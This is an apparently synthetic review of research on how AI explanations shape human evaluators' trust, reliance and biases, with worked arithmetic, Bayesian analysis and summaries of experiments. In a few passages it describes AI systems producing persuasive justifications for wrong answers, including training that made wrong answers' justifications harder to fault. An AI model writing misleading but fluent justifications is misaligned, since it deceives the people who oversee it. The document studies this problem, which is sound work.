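# How explanations change human evaluators' trust in AI, and how bias distorts that trust

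## Trust, reliance and bias: the terms and how they are measured

In many uses of AI, such as recommending diagnoses or flagging suspicious payments, a person has to judge the output before anyone acts on it. Developers often add an explanation, which is anything that accompanies an output to give a reason for it. They hope it will help the person accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones more reliably. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and AI safety have tested many times whether it does. Their results often seem to contradict one another, partly because they have meant different things by trust and measured it differently.

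*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether online hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with the help of an AI system's label and a short reason for it. The reason for a "deceptive" label might be that the praise is general and the writer mentions nothing particular about the room. ChatGPT wrote the reasons from a prompt that asked it to explain, in fewer than 50 words, why the review was genuine or why it was deceptive. Because the prompt supplied the verdict, ChatGPT would give a reason for a wrong verdict as readily as for a right one.

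The same forty words can contribute to two kinds of error. If the review is genuine, a person who accepts the label shows overreliance, which is accepting AI output that is wrong. If the review is deceptive, a person who finds the reason weak and calls the review genuine shows underreliance, which is rejecting output that is right.

### Trust and reliance

The person in the example is an evaluator, someone who judges whether an AI system's output is right or good, as a decision maker, rater, reviewer or judge. Trust is an evaluator's attitude, meaning how far they expect the system to be right. Reliance is their behaviour, meaning whether they follow its output. Overtrust and undertrust are the attitudes that correspond to overreliance and underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

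Published definitions vary slightly around this core. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) draw on John Lee and Katrina See's work on automation to define trust as the expectation of help towards one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

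A person's trust and reliance do not always match. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a bank customer may distrust the adviser and still conclude that following the advice is their best option. A customer who trusts the adviser may also turn down a particular suggestion. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

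A questionnaire about trust therefore measures behaviour only indirectly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and intended reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. The scores correlated even more weakly with how often participants used the explanations (r = 0.26). Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the system. Evaluators presumably should use the evidence, so a low score on such a scale is not always a bad sign.

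A designer who chooses between explanations by users' trust ratings can end up with the kind that lets more of the AI's errors through. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right about 75% of the plates, gave a recommendation. For half of the session it explained its recommendation by listing the ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half by showing four plates it had classed as similar. Participants trusted the system more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63% preferred it that way. But when the recommendation was wrong, they reached the right answer only 48% of the time with the lists, against 63% with the similar plates. When the recommendation was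 right, they did about equally well with either kind of explanation.

The same researchers also ran a proxy task, a simplified exercise that stands in for the real decision. A separate group of 183 people learned the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. Unlike participants in the real task, they trusted the system more when its explanations showed similar plates (3.55 against 3.40). Their accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal, because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skip it when deciding about food. Eleven further participants made the real decision while thinking aloud. Their preferences were much like those in the proxy task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them attend to them. Only 65 people saw explanations in the real task, and each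 saw few wrong recommendations, but a near-identical repetition of both experiments gave the same main results.

Calibration is how closely evaluators' stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, an evaluator who says they are 80% sure in each of 50 cases is well calibrated if about 40 of their answers are right. An explanation can worsen calibration by raising evaluators' confidence without making them more accurate, even if their final answers stay the same.

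### Kinds of explanation

For systems that sort inputs into classes, the most common explanation highlights the features that most influenced the output. Schemmer and colleagues used a technique called LIME to estimate how strongly each word of a hotel review pushed the classifier towards "fake" or "genuine", and coloured the words to match. Example-based explanations show similar cases, like the four plates of food. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output, such as the extra 3,000 euros in yearly income that would have got the applicant the loan.

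Language models have made written rationales, such as the forty words under the hotel review, easy to produce. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. Its own hypothesis was that such explanations would still help when an evaluator's trust is low, by stopping them from dismissing good advice.

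A system can also cite evidence, such as a passage or a source, that the evaluator can check independently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* measured the use of evidence and explanations separately, and the two correlated differently with trust, which suggests that the distinction is worth making. Finally, an evaluator may get arguments for both sides. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had half of their participants read a language model's case for each of two possible answers before talking to the model freely. This resembles debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer.

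### Biases that the evaluator brings

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. An evaluator with this bias might notice that the supposedly fake review describes the hotel's broken lift quite exactly, and still accept the label. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a system's advice because it comes from a system, often after seeing it err. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, links underreliance to both algorithm aversion and people's belief that they can decide well without advice.

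Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one encounters. In AI-assisted work, the anchor may be the system's verdict or, if the evaluator answers first, their own initial answer. Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, add that an early impression of how good a system is can influence later judgements, regardless of the system's actual accuracy.

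Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and to undervalue information that conflicts with it. The belief can be about the case, as when an evaluator already thinks that the hotel buys its reviews, or about the system. Recchia and colleagues remark that people hired to evaluate a model may assume it is very competent because someone is paying for the evaluation, and may carry that assumption into each judgement. Automation bias is then hard to distinguish from confirmation bias.

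Group-inherited bias is a prior belief or stereotype that an evaluator shares with a social, political, cultural or professional group. An auditor whose colleagues all think cash businesses cheat will more readily accept an AI's case against a restaurant than the same case against a software firm. The term refers to where the belief came from, unlike confirmation bias, which is the effect of a belief on how someone reads evidence. The origin matters when several people evaluate the same output, because colleagues who share the belief are likely to make the same mistake.

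None of these biases can be identified from a single wrong decision. An evaluator who accepts a false label may have deferred to the machine, agreed with it from the start, or been in a hurry. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs at least to know what the evaluator thought before seeing the advice.

### Own answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments measure reliance with a two-stage design. The evaluator first judges a case without help. The evaluator then sees the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, and gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Schemmer and colleagues took this design from older research on how people use human advisers.

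*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, the final answer can't show whether the person relied on that advice. When the two differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes.

| Own answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct reliance on the AI |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
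| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these outcomes into two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = initially wrong answers that the evaluator corrected after right advice ÷ all initially wrong answers that met right advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = initially right answers that the evaluator kept against wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that met wrong advice.

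Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A high score on only one of them is little evidence of good judgment, because an evaluator who always takes the advice scores 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second, and one who never takes it scores the reverse.

In their own experiment, 199 people each judged 16 hotel reviews, with or without coloured words as explanations. The colouring raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while RSR hardly changed (71.9% without colouring and 69.5% with it). Stated trust was also nearly the same, at 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them on a seven-point scale, so a study that used only the questionnaire would have missed the change in RAIR. Final accuracy was slightly higher with the colouring (56.3%) than without it (53.9%), on a task where guessing gives 50%.

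Other explanations move the two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a RAIR 0.3% to 32.9% higher than feature highlights alone, and an RSR 1.0% to 24.6% lower than no explanation. The intervals are wide, but the pattern looks like persuasion, because participants corrected more of their own mistakes and also gave up more of their right answers.

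Besides the two ratios, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out several cruder measures that are also in use. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the evaluator switched to the AI's answer. Neither takes account of whether the AI was right, so a rise in either could be good or bad.

Raees and Papangelis found 22 published studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Thirteen reported overreliance, eight reported underreliance, and ten used RAIR. The studies do not all define overreliance the same way. Suppose an evaluator thinks a genuine review is fake, the AI agrees, and the evaluator keeps that answer. Ten studies follow an older scheme that counts this as overreliance because the evaluator accepted wrong output. Another ten follow the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues,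 which excludes the case because the advice changed nothing. The same data could therefore produce different rates of overreliance. The narrower definition is better for measuring the effect of the advice, but researchers who did not record evaluators' first answers can use only the wider one.

Twenty of the 22 studies used the two-stage design, in which people give an answer before they see the AI's advice. Four used a one-stage design, in which people see the advice from the start (some papers report both). Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to analyse one-stage designs because, they argue, many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI's advice. Giving a first answer may also change the behaviour under study, because people can anchor on it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept their RAIR low. Two-stage experiments may therefore understate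 overreliance in workplaces where people see the AI's advice before making their own judgement.

All these measures require a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis observe that most of the studies concern classification, whereas generated text often has no fixed truth to compare it with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* makes a similar point about personal and moral advice.

### From reliance to accuracy

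In a yes-or-no task, evaluators who relied on an AI perfectly appropriately would get every final answer right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found in earlier experiments that explanations seldom bring evaluators close to this. A more modest aim is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

How often an evaluator follows the AI does not show whether they reach that aim. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and a person who follows it in 66.7% of cases. Final accuracy is 100% if that person overrides only wrong recommendations, and 33.3% if they override only right ones. Schoeffer and colleagues express final accuracy as the share of cases in which the evaluator accepts right advice plus the share in which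 they override wrong advice.

Overreliance and accuracy can rise together. In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, an evaluator accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. That makes 64 correct acceptances and 12 correct overrides, so 76 final answers are right. With explanations, the evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, which makes 72 correct acceptances and 6 correct overrides, so 78 final answers are right. Accuracy has risen by two percentage points, though it is still below the 80% the evaluator would get by accepting every answer unread. Overreliance, measured as the share of wrong answers accepted, has risen by 30 points.

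Now let the AI be right only half the time, and let the evaluator behave as before.

| Right final answers out of 100 | AI right in 80 | AI right in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 76 | 70 |
| With explanations | 78 | 60 |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 50 |

The same change in behaviour that gained two points now costs ten. To find where the gain turns into a loss, write p for the AI's accuracy, a for the share of right advice that the evaluator accepts and b for the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

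final accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b).

If explanations raise a by Δa and b by Δb, they add p·Δa right answers and take away (1 − p)·Δb. The two amounts are equal when

p = Δb ÷ (Δa + Δb) = 0.30 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.75.

Above an AI accuracy of 75% these explanations help, and below it they do harm.

The overrides show why. With the 80% AI, the evaluator overrode 28 answers without explanations and 14 with them. Of these overrides, 12 and 6 were justified, which is 43% in both cases. The explanations halved the number of overrides without making the evaluator better at choosing which answers to override. Since most of these overrides were mistakes, having fewer of them raised accuracy. With the 50% AI, three in four overrides were justified, so having fewer of them lowered accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes defining reliance as the probability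 of following the AI, and separately measuring the loss that arises because a person cannot tell good advice from bad. In the example, explanations raise reliance on the 80% AI from 72% to 86%.

In practice, evaluators change their behaviour as the AI's accuracy changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people soon over-rely on automation that performs well and under-rely on automation that performs badly. The arithmetic still matters for reading experiments, because the experimenter often decides how frequently the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was 86% accurate, but they picked the reviews so that participants saw it fail on half of them. Explanations like those in the invented example would produce a loss of ten points in a test where the AI is 50% accurate, but a gain of about four on an ordinary stream of reviews, where it is 86% accurate.

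## Theory: when an explanation can correct an evaluator's trust

If an explanation only makes evaluators accept more advice, its effect on their accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. To improve accuracy however often the AI is right, an explanation has to make evaluators accept more correct advice without making them accept more incorrect advice. Researchers have proposed three accounts of when explanations do this. The accounts differ on whether evaluators attend to an explanation's content, whether checking it is worth the effort, and whether the explanation makes a check possible.

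### The heuristic account

On the heuristic account, evaluators take the presence, length or fluency of an explanation as a sign of competence and pay little attention to its content. The best-known evidence predates these AI systems. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. The experimenter gave either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a "placebic" reason, which has the form of a reason but carries no information ("because I have to make copies"). When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the placebic reason and 94% with the real one. Langer and colleagues inferred that people were following a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason.

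When the experimenter had more pages than the other person, the figures were 24% with no reason, 24% with the empty reason and 42% with the real one. The empty reason no longer had any effect. The real one may have had some, though the difference fell short of conventional significance. The heuristic account is therefore limited, in that people should respond to the mere form of an explanation when agreeing is little trouble, but look at its content when agreeing is more trouble.

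In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. The real explanations referred to calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty. One placebic explanation was that the app needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm. None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of the ten in each of the other two groups. The median rating for trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones.

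The groups were too small for significance tests, and the placebic text had some content, since it promised the best result with the recommended meal. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a placebic group, because comparing an explanation only with no explanation can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of being given a reason.

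Length can act as a cue too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations from language models raised people's confidence in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants were still reading the explanations, since their confidence also followed how much uncertainty the explanations expressed. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) raises the concern that people who come to trust a system through facile explanations may later ask for fewer explanations.

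### The cost-benefit account

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is not an unavoidable feature of human thinking. They propose that people weigh, often without being aware of it, whether to engage with the task, by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer, or to accept the answer, which takes almost no effort. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

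On this view, many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. The account predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance more when the task is harder, and that overreliance will fall when the explanation is easier to follow or a right answer earns more. It also predicts that people will be willing to give up more pay for an explanation when the task is hard or the explanation is clear. Five experiments with mazes supported most of these predictions, but explanations made no difference on mazes of medium difficulty, where the researchers had expected an effect.

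A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Let q be the probability, in the evaluator's opinion, that the AI is right. Let d be the chance that a check exposes a wrong answer and lets the evaluator correct it, v the value of a right answer over a wrong one, and c the cost of checking. Ignoring the risk of rejecting a right answer by mistake, checking pays when

(1 − q)·d·v > c.

Suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents and a check catches 90% of errors. An evaluator who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time should be willing to spend up to 0.20 × 0.90 × 50 = 9 cents' worth of effort on checking. One who thinks it is right 98% of the time should spend at most 0.9 cents' worth. Overtrust therefore weakens the motive for reading the explanation that might correct it. If the mere presence of an explanation also raises the evaluator's estimate of how often the AI is right, as on the heuristic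 account, it can discourage the check it was meant to support. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep differences in trust out of their experiments, so they did not test this feedback.

They also cite a study of clinicians who lacked the time to use feature-based explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. In the inequality, time pressure raised c, and the clinicians wanted a better basis for q.

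The account's weakness is that it can fit almost any result if researchers estimate the effort involved afterwards. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in an earlier experiment because judging the sentiment of a text was too easy, and because the explanations for the logic questions were too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but a fair test needs a measure of effort taken before the result is known, such as how long people take to check an explanation.

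### The verifiability account

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the evaluator verify the answer. In their main example, an AI is asked whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If the AI just answers "yes", the evaluator has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If it also highlights a path, the evaluator can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Colouring a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once.

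The same type of explanation can let an evaluator check an AI's answer to one question but not to another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source shows where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Some explanations can confirm an answer but not refute it. If the highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is bad, but the maze may still have another path. Fok and Weld conjecture that to check which of three exits is nearest, the evaluator would need to see the shortest path to each.

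Most explanations in experiments show which features influenced the model. These sometimes expose an obvious error, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps enough. The AI may be wrong for a credible reason, so the evaluator sees nothing suspicious in the explanation. It may also be right for a bad reason, and then the evaluator either rejects a correct answer or has to solve the case without the AI's help.

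A verifiable explanation can make even a poor system useful. In one hypothetical case, an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognise its right answers with certainty. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80), and someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 showed it, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores were also enough to produce it without any explanation. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld judged verifiability themselves, for studies whose results they could see. Raters who did not know the results would have provided a stronger test.

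Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the model actually reached its output, matters little for a single decision. They are answering the objection that a good explanation must be faithful. If someone guesses an answer and then constructs a proof, the proof is unfaithful to the guess, but a reader can still use it to check the answer. The full list of weights in a large linear model is faithful, but nobody can check an answer with it. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system is good at.

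Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) provide the basis for a more serious objection in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They ask how much an explanation could improve the decisions of an ideal agent who draws every correct inference from the available information. They prove that if the explanation is a function of the case's features and the model's prediction, an agent who already has both gains nothing from it. Such explanations can help people only because people don't extract all the information in the features. The highlighted path fits this description, since it was already in the maze. But so does an explanation that draws a doctor's attention to an overlooked symptom, which may improve the diagnosis without verifying it.

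Whether this refutes Fok and Weld depends on what "verify" means. If verifying an answer means establishing that it is right, their claim looks too strong. If it includes getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones, their claim is nearly true by definition. Their description of verifiability as a spectrum is closer to the second meaning.

Guo and colleagues also estimate how much information explanations convey by themselves. Using hospital records, chest X-rays and payoffs chosen for illustration, they found that ideal use of the case information would improve decisions by about 25% over deciding without looking at the case. None of the four kinds of explanation they tried came close to this on its own, so a doctor would still have to read the X-ray. Similar cases conveyed more than feature highlights.

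Many decisions also depend on events that no one can verify in advance, such as whether a borrower will repay. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical files and identical AI advice, one of whom repays while the other defaults. If we judge by outcomes, following the advice was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the evaluator follows whichever is more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment. This requires the evaluator to estimate a probability.

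### The Bayesian form

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the AI is right after the evaluator has seen some evidence E, which can be the explanation itself or the result of checking it:

P(right | E) = P(E | right) × P(right) ÷ P(E).

The same rule with "wrong" in place of "right" gives the probability that the AI is wrong. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and leaves

P(right | E) ÷ P(wrong | E) = [P(right) ÷ P(wrong)] × [P(E | right) ÷ P(E | wrong)].

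The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the AI is right divided by its probability if the AI is wrong. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, the prior odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If the AI writes a persuasive text for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, and a persuasive text raises the probability that the answer is right from 80% to about 81%. If the explanation instead allows a check that 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers pass, passing multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, and failing multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.07.

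| What the evaluator finds | Right answers (of 80) | Wrong answers (of 20) | Probability that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive text | 72 | 17 | 81% |
| Unpersuasive text | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| Check passed | 76 | 6 | 93% |
| Check failed | 4 | 14 | 22% |

In a yes-or-no task, an evaluator with no other information should accept any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. The text never justifies a rejection, because the AI's answer is still 73% likely to be right when the text is unpersuasive. Accepting everything is therefore the best policy and gives 80 right answers, while rejecting the unpersuasive cases would give 75. With the check, the evaluator should accept the answers that pass and reject those that fail, which gives 76 + 14 = 90 right answers.

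The likelihood ratio depends largely on how easily a wrong answer can be given as good an explanation as a right one. When ChatGPT writes a reason for whichever verdict the prompt supplies, as in the hotel-review experiment, the ratio is probably close to 1. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast with AI models as judges. A made-up rule is hard to pass off as correct in puzzles with several worked examples, because it has to fit all of them, but a made-up account of what a computer program does is easy to pass off on a judge who doesn't run the program. Proof is the extreme case. In the formal model of *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024), some findings can never be false positives, so they make the likelihood ratio infinite.

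The three accounts fit together in these terms. Verifiability concerns the true likelihood ratio, and the cost-benefit account concerns whether the evaluator makes the effort to obtain the evidence. The heuristic account describes an evaluator who skips the check and infers a high ratio from how the text looks.

### Where bias enters

An evaluator can misjudge the prior odds or the likelihood ratio. Suppose a tax office uses an AI to flag businesses for audit, and 80% of its flags are right. It flags a restaurant, with the explanation that most of the takings are in cash. Honest restaurants also take a lot of cash, so suppose, as with the persuasive text, this explanation accompanies 90% of right flags and 85% of wrong ones. Four auditors read the explanation.

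| Auditor | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio assumed | Resulting belief that the flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges both correctly | 4 to 1 | 1.06 | 81% |
| Thinks the system hardly ever errs | 19 to 1 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Thinks, like her colleagues, that cash businesses cheat | 4 to 1 | 5 | 95% |
| Thinks, like his colleagues, that the system picks on restaurants | 4 to 1 | 0.2 | 44% |

The third and fourth auditors start from the same odds and read the same sentence. The third ends with overtrust because she sees cash as strong evidence of fraud, while the fourth ends with undertrust because he sees the mention of cash as a sign of the system's prejudice. The second and third auditors reach the same figure for different reasons. A single trust rating after the explanation could not distinguish them, even though they would need different remedies. A record of the system's past errors might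 correct the second auditor's trust, but the third would need to see how many honest restaurants take cash.

An evaluator can also count the same information about a group twice. For example, an auditor might start with high odds because restaurants take cash, then raise them again when the explanation mentions cash.

An auditor with a wrong prior can make the wrong decision even with a good check. If the second auditor had the check from the earlier example and the flag failed it, her odds would fall from 19 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1, or 58%, so she would still accept a flag that has a 22% chance of being right. An auditor who starts at 1 to 4 would reach only 44% after a passed check, and would reject a flag that is 93% likely to be right. Automation bias in the full sense is worse than a high prior because it includes neglect of contrary evidence, so the failed check would hardly change the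 auditor's odds. A second opinion from a colleague who shares the auditor's belief may add little.

Some evidence suggests that people do read explanations through such assumptions. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants expected the AI to be mostly correct. A model in which they projected their own beliefs onto the AI and compared its explanations with those beliefs matched their responses better than a model based only on their prior expectations. Evaluators who read explanations this way would give the most credit to reasoning that resembles their own, even when it repeats mistakes they learned in their profession.

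### What would count against each account

The accounts differ most clearly on a wrong answer whose long, fluent explanation contains an easily found error. On the heuristic account, most evaluators will accept the answer. On the cost-benefit account, they will reject it if enough is at stake. On the verifiability account, the explanation should help anyone who knows the subject well enough to follow it.

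The heuristic account would be hard to defend if explanations generally raised acceptance of right advice but not of wrong advice. Two recent experiments did not find this pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

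The account would also be weakened if empty or misleading explanations failed to increase acceptance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest and gave some of them "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect the AI's reasoning. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than with none. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, neither of two kinds of explanation changed how confident participants were in their decisions (5.78 and 5.70 on a seven-point scale, against 5.78 without an explanation). Evidently, adding an explanation isn't always enough to raise confidence or reliance.

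If people overrelied on AI just as much when checking became much easier or the reward for a right answer became much larger, that would be evidence against the cost-benefit account. The most useful comparison so far comes from *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), in which people judged whether a question-answering system was right. They judged more accurately with longer explanations than with concise ones when they read them on a screen, but less accurately when they heard them. If length were only a cue to competence, longer explanations should not have improved error detection in either case. A difference in effort explains the result more easily, because a reader can skim and look back while a listener has to remember everything.

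An explanation that does not let people check the answer would refute the verifiability account if it still helped them perform better than the AI and better than they do with only its answers and confidence scores. A checkable explanation that did not help capable, motivated evaluators would also count against the account. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this second case. Nineteen students judged a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning, which could presumably be checked line by line. But the study was small, and the students were already good at judging the answers unaided, so the reasoning had little to add.

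Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure that could make the verifiability account easier to test. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the justification. They then measure how accurate raters are in each group when they see the justification, and average the four results. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, however accurate the model is. When language models acted as raters, further training made the answering models much more accurate but did not consistently improve this score. After one model was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the rate at which its justifications helped raters catch wrong answers they had otherwise missed fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made the justifications for wrong answers more fluent and so harder to fault. The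 language models agreed only moderately with the students, but such a score would let researchers predict, before an experiment, which explanations will help people.

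## Laboratory experiments with lay participants

These accounts are easiest to test with lay people, simple tasks, and explanations taken from a classifier or written by the experimenters. Participants usually come from Mechanical Turk or Prolific, websites that pay people for short online jobs. Each participant judges a series of cases with known right answers, so experimenters can count how often people follow good and bad advice. But participants know little about the task and can lose at most a small bonus, so their behaviour may differ from that of professionals.

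Early experiments often paired people with an AI that was much better than they were. When Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, the AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time. Explanations raised participants' accuracy, but anything else that made them defer to such an AI would have raised it too.

### Confidence scores compared with explanations

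Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, pointed out that participants in the hotel-review experiment had become more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. They wanted a task in which people and the AI were closer in skill. Participants saw eight facts about someone from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. To make up for participants' lack of expertise, the researchers showed, beside each fact, the chance out of ten that someone who shared that characteristic earned more than $50,000. Participants earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two for each wrong one.

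After 20 practice cases, each of 72 participants judged 40 more. They first made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half saw the AI's prediction before choosing, and the other half chose without seeing it. Half of each group also saw a confidence score, the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The experimenters phrased it as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

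To get enough low-confidence cases, Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. This lowered the AI's accuracy from 84% on ordinary data to 75%. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own.

Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, participants chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores therefore led people to rely on the AI more when it was more reliable, which is what designers hope explanations will do, but final accuracy did not improve. Cases that the AI was unsure about were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. When they rejected a doubtful answer, their own was no better on average. When the AI was confident, people had usually already reached the same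 answer.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with coloured bars that showed how far each fact had pushed the model towards a high or low income. They reasoned that the bars might look mixed when the model was unsure, which would make people more cautious. But participants who saw the bars followed the AI about equally often at every level of confidence, much like participants with no extra information. Final accuracy did not differ significantly either, and was if anything lower with the bars. However, each of the three groups had only nine people, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

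### An AI about as accurate as the participants

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) listed eight earlier results on explanations. None showed complementary performance, in which people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. In one task, predicting incomes, people were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. Explanations had moved people's accuracy towards the AI's, as would happen if people simply accepted more of its advice. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

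The experiment had 1,626 participants across three tasks, with a target of about 100 in each condition. In two tasks, participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly, and people in pilot studies judged 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI. In the third task, participants answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), on which the AI scored 65% and people in the pilot scored 67%.

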